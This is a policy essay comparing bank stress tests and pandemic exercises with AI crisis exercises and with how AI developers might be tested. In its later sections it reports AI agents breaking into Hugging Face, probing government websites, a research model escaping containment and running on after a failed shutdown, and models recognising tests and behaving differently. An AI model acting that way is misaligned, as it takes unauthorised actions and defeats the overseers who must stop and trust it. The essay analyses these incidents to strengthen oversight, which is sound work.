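Aikman's comparisons are suggestive but not conclusive. A bank's share price can be low because investors expect years of poor profits, even if they don't expect it to fail. The IMF tested different banks, and a bank with a ratio below 8% can still be solvent.

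Til Schuermann, a former New York Fed official who now works at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, had defended stress tests earlier that month. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre, he pointed out that American banks' common equity rose from just under 5% of assets at the end of 2006 ($486 billion against $10.1 trillion) to almost 9% at the end of 2024 ($2.1 trillion against $23.6 trillion). He thinks stress tests were the main cause, although international capital rules also became stricter in that period. If he is right, banks pass because the tests have already made them stronger.

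Aikman also criticises the defence that supervisors make their scenarios extra severe to compensate for optimistic models. He argues that this gives a reassuring total without revealing where the weaknesses are, and that banks repeatedly told how safe they are may take more risks.

Both men could be right, because the tests may have forced banks to hold much more capital and still give supervisors little new information. The two men also agree on much of the remedy. Both want supervisors to make more use of reverse stress tests, and Schuermann wants at least three scenarios because interest rates can't both rise and fall in one scenario.

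### Britain's pandemic exercises

Pandemic planning provides a similar example outside finance. In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic that involved ministers, health officials and local emergency planners. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus had spread widely and the vaccine had not yet arrived.

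The official report concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a pandemic that severe. Social care, for example, would have struggled to look after large numbers of patients discharged from hospital. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes without first testing many of them for Covid-19. The government had not carried out most of the report's recommendations by then, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

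Acting on the findings of Cygnus would have fixed only part of the problem, because the exercise started when the virus was already widespread and participants had no reason to practise stopping it. Crimson Contagion left a similar gap by neglecting testing.

The scenario came from the government's usual planning standard, the "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. This standard is similar to "severe but plausible". In the reasonable worst case for influenza, half the population would fall ill and hundreds of thousands would die. For a new infectious disease other than influenza, planners assumed a few thousand cases and at most a few hundred deaths.

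The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single influenza scenario and recommended planning for a wider range. The influenza scenario was severe enough, with more deaths than Covid-19 caused in Britain. But planners had assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the illness and deaths. They also had a second scenario, but it was too small to give them a reason to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

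In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, some officials held a smaller exercise called Alice about an outbreak of a different virus, the coronavirus that causes MERS. Participants discussed quarantine and supplies of protective equipment, and asked for a closer look at how South Korea had traced the contacts of infected people. The government did not publish the report until 2021.

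## What crisis exercises about AI have shown

Governments, research institutes and companies now hold AI crisis exercises similar to Exercise Cygnus, the UK's 2016 pandemic flu exercise. Most are tabletop exercises, so nobody runs a dangerous model or shuts down any systems. The organisers want to see who would take charge and whether those people could act quickly on poor information.

### Three governments and one attack

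The most useful series of exercises so far took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Each of the three sessions put 15 to 20 senior officials in the roles of cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

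The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the first turn, ministers could at least put pressure on that developer. In the second, they faced an equally capable competing model with few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and criminals could use it regardless of what ministers had persuaded FlowGPT's developer to do.

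Officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and a government that handles 50 serious ones in a normal week might reasonably treat 80 as a bad week. Participants spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis. Under Mengesha's proposed registry, organisations would be asked for triggers of this kind.

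Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers one way to set a threshold for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Apollo, which tests models for deception, took 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and compared them by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it begins). The mildest category, "deviation", covers incidents that cause less economic damage than US agencies use to define a national-level event. The middle category covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort, and the last covers human extinction.

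A trigger based only on damage would often come too late, because a government can act most easily before most of the damage has happened. How long a problem has lasted might be a better early trigger. For example, a rule could require a developer to call the government if it had failed to stop a model for an hour, even if the model had done no harm yet.

The officials also found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer, because doing so meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted, and accepting the economic cost of turning against a strategic asset. They had no real money or reputation at stake in the exercise. A minister who had stood beside the company's founder to announce the funding would have stronger reasons to delay, so the problem would probably be worse in a real crisis.

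Much of the remaining difficulty came from missing information. The officials could not independently assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. National agencies had not reviewed how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not tell what to protect first. Participants thought public funding could help, since a government can make access to information a condition of the money. The tie to the developer that made ministers hesitate in the crisis could therefore have helped them get information about the model beforehand.

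All three sessions used the same script, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The organisers decided that the developer would have state backing and that nobody could reliably evaluate its model. But a government can check the finding about infrastructure without another exercise, by asking its agencies whether they have done the review.

### A loss-of-control crisis in Washington

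The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one simulation, which the American think tank held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and learned that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

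The teams had to decide how far to trust the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible. The institute concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit threats this fast and ambiguous.

This is weaker evidence than the European series. The institute's short account describes the questions the teams struggled with, but not what they decided or how long they took. The script also had several emergencies overlap, so it is hard to tell which of them the participants couldn't handle. McNamara avoided this problem by adding the parts of his Soviet threat one at a time, and the European exercises similarly held back the open-weight model until the second turn.

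Huang's remark fits other evidence. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, finds extensive work on preventing them and very little on what to do after one begins. He proposes planning how to contain and neutralise the threat, and how to make infrastructure and institutions able to withstand it.

### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running of these projects. It began as a role-play game, and its designers had held 30 events when they wrote *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They hoped the game would reveal important decision points and research gaps, as well as educate the players. Teams play governments and technology companies that compete to develop AI, usually over several fictional years.

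*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The facilitators thought the games showed that a race destabilises relations between the players and that much depends on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

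These findings depend on the rules the game's designers wrote, however many games are played. If the rules make it risky to develop AI quickly, races will go badly in game after game. Financial incentives are a smaller concern, since about half the games were unpaid and facilitators often waived their fees for the others. Since 2024 the game has belonged to a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, whose aims include raising awareness of AI's risks. That is a good reason to run the game, but it also means the organisers want players to learn a particular lesson.

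The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, held about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. Participants played political leaders, company executives and AI systems. Such games can help a writer notice that a government would probably react to an event the draft had treated as private. They are poor evidence that the event will happen, because the players start from the forecasters' assumptions about how fast AI improves.

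### Did anyone change a plan?

The clearest case is a 2024 exercise run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It took place on 13 June at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with OpenAI and Nvidia among the participants, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose what the fictional incident was. SecurityWeek reported that the agency would turn the lessons into a playbook for cooperation during AI security incidents, then test the playbook in a second exercise. CISA has since held that exercise, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, and published the playbook in January 2025.

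That is a sensible way to use an exercise, because the second session could show whether anyone had learned from the first. But the playbook covers voluntary information-sharing, which helps only when a company knows it has an incident to report.

Other exercises have mainly produced more research. The Institute for Security and Technology said its simulation would inform its next project on loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) then examined the warning signs of such an event. RAND has run a series of exercises in the United States called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used one scenario from the series, "Viral Uplift", to propose better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread and earlier detection of biological threats, along with playbooks for using them. A government would still have to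 adopt these proposals.

AI companies hold exercises too, but they keep the results private. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

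According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. An exercise like that tests a company's political strategy, and it might prepare executives well for a hearing without helping them stop an attack. The companies may have fixed technical problems after other exercises without telling anyone, so the short public list of changes doesn't prove that exercises rarely matter.

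### How much an exercise can prove

Exercises are better at finding faults in a plan than at showing that it works. Suppose a government's plan requires someone to order a cloud company to shut down a stolen model. If no participant can name an official with that power, a single session has revealed a real problem, which a lawyer can quickly confirm. Even many smooth sessions would be much weaker evidence that the plan works, because the organisers choose what goes wrong and the participants may assume that every order works.

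An exercise can also measure delays, but real delays may differ. If officials need 90 minutes to agree on who should chair a meeting, they might be quicker in a real emergency because they would take it more seriously, or slower because some would be asleep or on holiday. The measurements are most useful for finding which step takes longest.

No exercise can show how likely its scenario is, since the crisis is written in advance. Curi found that many people in the industry expected a major AI incident within six to twelve months. They may be right, but their exercises are not evidence for it, and taking part in a vivid simulated crisis may make a real one seem more likely than it is.

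An official playing a president in an exercise cannot show what the president would do. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. President Trump, who thought fears about AI were overblown, said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). An exercise in which a cautious civil servant played him would have been a poor guide to his response.

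### OpenAI's September pause

In July, OpenAI faced an unscripted crisis when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and rewrote its procedures. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. It expanded the monitoring, which it estimated would need about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity.

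If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company also gave staff 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the August rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the escape, rather than nearly three hours after it.

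OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with better alignment. It also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had not balanced this persistence well enough against unauthorised behaviour.

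OpenAI stopped quickly, but the episode is weak evidence of what it would do in a close race, because its main rival was also calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had paused some of its own work after similar incidents and resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An eleven-day pause is also weak evidence of whether a company could sustain a six-month one.

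The escape also tested the August safeguards. Jeremy Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, that it suggested they were insufficient. That is fair, but the monitoring had worked. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the July attack, states that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's own monitor detected the escape within 15 minutes. Detection had improved much more than the ability to stop the model. However, the September record may be incomplete, because the research group Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

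### What a reverse test might have found

OpenAI described its new procedures in November. The table compares some of them with questions a reverse stress test could have raised earlier. The first column is inference, since nobody can know what a test would have found.

| Question for a tester | What happened | OpenAI's later procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models could escape without anyone noticing? | Before August, monitoring left out some work in which models used tools | Monitors track all activity by frontier research models |
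| What if the automatic shutdown fails? | It failed on 20 September, and the model ran for another two and a half hours | A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system goes down |
| Who would tell the victims, and when? | Australian authorities learned in September that an agent had bypassed restrictions on a government website in June | Employees can flag incidents for disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements |

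The tester would start from a failure, such as a model that has been using the internet for three hours while everyone believes it is offline. For that to happen, the model has to escape and the company has to fail to stop it, either because it doesn't notice or because it notices but can't act. The tester can examine both ways the company could fail without knowing how the model would escape.

The first route should have been easy to find before July. OpenAI knew which activities its monitors covered, so a tester could have compared those activities with a list of all the work in which models used tools. OpenAI has admitted the gap in monitoring. California also alleges in a lawsuit that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

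The failed shutdown is a harder case. In a tabletop exercise, someone would probably have said that the system would stop the model automatically, and the group would have moved on. A tester working backwards would have to ask what happens if it doesn't. Even then, discussion might not have revealed the fault. The company would have had to trigger an alert on a harmless run and time how long it took to stop.

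The new design addresses this weakness without anyone having to anticipate the cause. In September, a broken shutdown left the model running. Now, if the central system fails, the models stop, much as a train's air brakes come on when the pressure drops. The 35 seconds count only from the moment someone orders a halt, so a faster halt alone would not have helped if most of the September delay came from people waiting or deciding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI has also made the pause automatic when a model reaches the internet.

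Hindsight makes all this look easier than it was. Before July, a tester would have had dozens of other failures to consider, such as stolen weights or a dishonest employee, and might have started with one of those. That excuse is weaker for the period after July, because a second escape was the obvious failure to start from and OpenAI had about two months to ask how it would stop one.

A reverse test would have been less likely to find the gap the model used. Security specialists who attack the system directly are better at finding such gaps, and OpenAI now has teams of its own models trying to escape. But OpenAI still thinks its containment could be breached, so it has to prepare for another escape.

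Other developers may have the same weakness. Axios reported that in one of Anthropic's incidents, an outside organisation's test environment allowed internet access by mistake. Both companies had assumed that a model was offline. A tester with access to both could have asked how quickly each would find out that it wasn't.

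## Who could test AI developers, and what would follow a failed test?

Somebody would have to give a tester the right to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how quickly they would notice an escaped model. Deciding what a developer should have to do after failing such a test is harder, and nobody has settled it.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge explains that regulators usually make a weak bank build up capital by giving up dividends or share buybacks. This remedy is unusually convenient because a bank that is €2 billion short can raise exactly that amount and keep lending while it does so. The capital will absorb losses from a housing crash, a war or a fraud, so it protects the bank even if the supervisor tested for the wrong crisis.

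### What could take the place of capital?

No single remedy does all of this for an AI developer. The main candidates each suit a different weakness.

| Remedy | Weakness it suits | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay a release | Safeguards against misuse by customers are too weak | The company's own staff still use the model, and a thief could still steal it |
| Tighten security | A thief could copy the weights | The work may take months, and it cannot bring back weights that have already gone |
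| Halt training | The developer can't reliably contain or stop the model | Existing models stay in use, and rivals carry on |
| Reserve emergency funds and powers | The developer can't afford a pause, or nobody can order one quickly | The danger itself |

A delayed release is the easiest consequence to enforce, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But OpenAI's two escapes in 2026 happened during testing and research, so a delay would not have prevented either.

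A halt is the most expensive remedy, but it can be partial. If a developer took three hours to stop a runaway model, a regulator could limit the developer to a tenth of its usual number of agents until it had cut the time to ten minutes. The regulator could then match the remedy to the size of the problem, much as bank supervisors can.

Emergency funds are the closest equivalent to bank capital. Suppose a developer expects to lose $1.5 billion a month during a pause, because customers would leave for rivals while most of its costs continued. A six-month pause would cost $9 billion. If the developer has only $4 billion that it hasn't already promised to chip makers and landlords, it is $5 billion short, and a regulator could tell it to raise the difference. Such a reserve would replace the kind of financial promise that Anthropic has dropped. It would weaken the excuse that the company could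 not survive a pause, though it would not make anyone order one.

Governments can sometimes stop a release quickly without waiting for a new AI law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. But telling developers beforehand what they have to show would be fairer and more useful, and an export control is probably a poor way to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

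### Why the 2009 test could be honest

Judge argues that the first American stress test was rigorous partly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money from investors. Without such funds, regulators are reluctant to run a public test that might reveal bad news, because the news could make the system more fragile and they could not contain the damage.

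Fed governor Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009, agrees in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the government backstop played a big role. He adds that other agencies had guaranteed some of the banks' borrowing, and that regulators gave the weak banks six months to fix their shortfalls. Without that support, naming the weak banks could have started a run on each of them.

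An AI authority could end up in the position Judge describes if it discovered that a developer can't reliably shut down a model that thousands of hospitals and banks use every day. If it publishes the finding, attackers learn about the weakness and customers may have to give up the model overnight. If it has no power to order a repair, it also reveals that nobody is in charge. Even well-intentioned officials would be tempted to choose an easier test next time, or to describe the problem as minor, as supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank.

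The equivalent of the $700 billion would therefore have to exist before the first serious test. It might include a legal power to stop a model within hours, money for urgent repairs to software that the model could break into, and arrangements for essential customers to switch to another supplier. These arrangements may matter most, because an official who has to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and closing a hospital will probably leave the model running.

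Some developers say they would support a pause if their competitors paused too, but the Future of Life Institute found that these proposals did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A tester therefore could not yet rely on them as a backstop.

The comparison with 2009 is limited because the banks lacked money, and money solved their problem. If a developer fails because nobody knows how to align its most capable model, no fund can buy a solution in six months. The only real backstop is then the power to halt development, which a government can use directly only on developers within its reach. Using public money to pay for pauses could also make developers careless. In 2009 the Treasury usually took shares in return for its help, and an AI fund would need to require something similar.

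### How much should developers know in advance?

Until recently, the Fed kept important details of its stress test models secret. Barr compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. In his best example, from the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing the contracts at prices that would soon have become prohibitive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. An AI developer could do something similar by hiring extra reviewers for the week of a test.

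Banks can also exploit mistakes in a published model. Suppose the model predicts that two kinds of loan would each lose 4% in a recession, but the second kind, which pays more interest, would really lose 8%. A bank that moves €10 billion from the first kind to the second still shows a loss of €400 million in the test, but its actual loss in a recession would double to €800 million. If every bank responds to the model this way, they will all be exposed to the same underestimated losses.

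Banks can prepare for the Fed's stress test to some extent even when its models are secret, because the results have been so predictable. Researchers at the Office of Financial Research warned in 2017 that banks might prepare for a predictable test and neglect risks that were harder to detect, according to the Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test*.

In October 2025, Fed staff proposed that the Fed disclose the equations, variables, coefficients and limitations of every stress-test model (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). The public could comment before any material change, meaning one that could move a single bank's CET1 ratio by at least 20 basis points or the banks' average by at least 10. The Fed would publish draft scenarios around 15 October and finalize them by 15 February.

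The final rules of September 2026 largely followed these proposals, as 鲍 reported. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever does more damage. This should make that part of the test harder to game. Starting in 2028, the Fed will average results over two years.

Aiken and colleagues gave good reasons for disclosing the models. Academics and analysts can point out errors in a published model, banks can plan better if they know how a new business will affect their requirements, and investors can judge the banks' risks more accurately. Disclosure is also fairer, because a model that can cost a bank billions of dollars works much like a law, and people can usually read laws and object to them. The staff admitted that disclosure could encourage a "model monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same model, and could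 delay updates while risks built up in areas where the test was less strict.

Barr thought the delay had already begun. The Fed froze banks' capital buffers in February 2026, and they will stay frozen until 2027, when models that reflect public comments may be ready, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called the old buffers outdated and objected that several model changes had made the test milder. Fed staff had expected the changes to leave overall capital requirements about the same.

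Averaging has a similar drawback. If a bank's capital falls by two percentage points in one year's test and four in the next, its average is three, so only half of the increase counts at first. That delay may be tolerable for banks, but averaging would be a bad rule for an AI developer, whose models can change completely within a year.

Barr would rather separate the stress test from capital requirements. The Fed could then keep its models private, change them quickly and run several scenarios. It would raise ordinary capital requirements to compensate, though he concedes that these would fit each bank's risks less closely. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted by 鲍, also wants a flexible test that supervisors use to find weaknesses and push banks to fix them. Til Schuermann argues in his article for the Systemic Risk Centre that more disclosure is generally better, but that there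 can be too much because banks behave strategically.

Other industries face the same choice between using tests to learn about risks and using them to enforce standards. Microsoft commissioned eight studies, including Judge's, and its overview, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, contrasts aviation and medicines, where products must pass strict tests before sale, with cybersecurity and banking, where a test may mainly provide useful information about risk. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in the lighter approach, but the distinction is real. The danger of the lighter approach is that nobody acts on the information, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

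AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. But some tests of a developer's plan would still work even if everyone knew about them. A regulator could announce that at some point, day or night, it will order a developer to stop a harmless run within ten minutes. The only good way to prepare is to build a shutdown that works. Regulators could heavily penalise failures on published tests like this one, and keep more inventive scenarios secret for finding weaknesses rather than punishing them.

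### What the law requires, and how developers score

Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer to test its whole plan against an adverse scenario.

The EU's code of practice is the more demanding of the two. A developer that signs it must give its safety plan to the EU's AI Office and review at least once a year whether the plan is adequate and whether the company is following it. A reviewer could use a stress test to judge whether the plan is adequate, but the code does not require one. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, so the EU would have ways to respond to a failed test.

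California's SB 53 also requires large developers to review their plans every year. The plans must cover how the company would respond to a serious safety incident, but the company doesn't have to rehearse that response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own plan, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, so $1 million is about five minutes of their combined revenue. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vague plans that commit them to little, since those are harder to violate.

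Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI found many vague promises. In December 2025, they scored twelve companies' plans on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without solving new scientific problems.

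Two of the low scores matter especially for stress testing. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is the main purpose of a reverse stress test. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. As a result, testers of these plans would often have to set the pass mark themselves, whereas a bank's tester can compare the final capital ratio with a hurdle rate.

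The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, had similar results. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C+. The institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Four of the nine companies had not published a full framework.

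The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, although the outside panel awarded the grades. Both sets of ratings also predate the new procedures that OpenAI described in November. More importantly, they measure written promises and reported practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it commits to in its plan, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A plan could therefore score highly and still fail in its first real emergency.

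### Four possible testers

In the American system that Judge describes, the regulator sets the scenario, the bank supplies data, and the regulator calculates the result with its own model. These three roles are not all in place for AI, but several organisations could take on some of them.

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness | Can it order a remedy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Knows its own systems | Pays for any bad result | Yes, if its leaders agree |
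| A paid auditor | Can compare several companies | May fear losing its customer | No |
| An AI security institute | Understands the most capable models | Usually depends on developers for access | Usually not |
| A financial supervisor | Has tested whole industries | Knows less about AI, and its job is limited to finance | Only over the firms it regulates |

Developers will have to do some of the testing themselves, because outsiders can't know details such as which team would answer an overnight alert. Judge points out that banks' own tests also show supervisors how well each bank manages risk, so even a flattering self-test can be informative if somebody checks it. Most AI companies have nobody independent to do that. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.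 The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's safety group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' approval.

AI developers could instead pay outside auditors to test them, but the credit-rating agencies show how that arrangement can fail. Before the financial crisis, a bank that had bundled mortgages into securities paid an agency to rate them. A few large banks brought in much of the business and could take it to a competitor if they disliked a rating. These banks also knew a good deal about how the agencies worked, so they could adjust a bundle until it just qualified for the top grade. Regulations made the ratings hard to ignore, because some investors could buy only securities that an approved agency had rated highly. The agencies badly underestimated the risk, so everyone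 who relied on their ratings made the same mistake at the same time.

An AI auditor would have even fewer possible customers, and losing one could put it out of business. A government could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself, paying it from a levy on all developers, and forbidding developers to dismiss it. The auditor would also need to keep some of its scenarios secret, or developers could adjust their plans to pass, as banks adjusted their bundles. These measures would remove the worst incentives, but they wouldn't guarantee a good audit.

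AI security institutes don't depend on developers as paying customers. The British institute has tested the most capable models and helped run crisis exercises for ministers, so it probably has the best mix of skills for writing a scenario. But it is a research body and can't order a developer to delay a release. It also belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Officials in the European exercises hesitated to act against a company their own government had promoted, and an institute inside a ministry could come under the same pressure.

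Central banks usually have more legal independence from ministers and years of practice in challenging companies' figures. They could teach an AI authority how to run one scenario across many firms and look for conflicts between their rescue plans. It would make little sense for central banks to do the whole job, since they have no particular expertise in biological weapons and no mandate to prevent them.

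### Britain's argument about AI stress tests

The AI stress tests publicly debated in Britain would test banks and other financial firms, not AI developers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing* reports the MPs' concern that many firms might use similar automated systems, which could reinforce one another when markets were already under strain. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the inquiry that such tests could be "extremely valuable".

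The committee also accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that stress tests were useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, the Bank was analysing a range of plausible ways AI could affect the economy and financial markets, and would use the results to shape its wider programme of tests. It was also running simulations to see whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell together.

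Breeden also pointed to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and the authorities. Its AI taskforce had published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, so that firms could test their defences. A bank could use these scenarios to learn whether it would withstand such an attack, but not whether the developer of the AI tools could have prevented it.

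The Bank has since moved closer to the committee's position. In July, it was exploring "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly (*Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). The governor, Andrew Bailey, then warned the G20 countries that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", Fitzgerald reported at the end of August (*New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). By October, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal (*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

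In November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) adds that the Bank is preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate responses to several cyber incidents at once. Unlike the industry scenarios, that exercise will test the public institutions. But the 2027 test is about cyberattacks and disrupted services, not the market shocks the committee had asked about.

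Another of the committee's recommendations could eventually bring AI developers into the tests. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026 as "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the Treasury had designated no companies by April but expected to make its first decisions during the year. A designated company has to test whether it could keep its services running through a severe but plausible disruption. To plan for an escaped model, the regulator would instead need to know whether the company could switch the model off.
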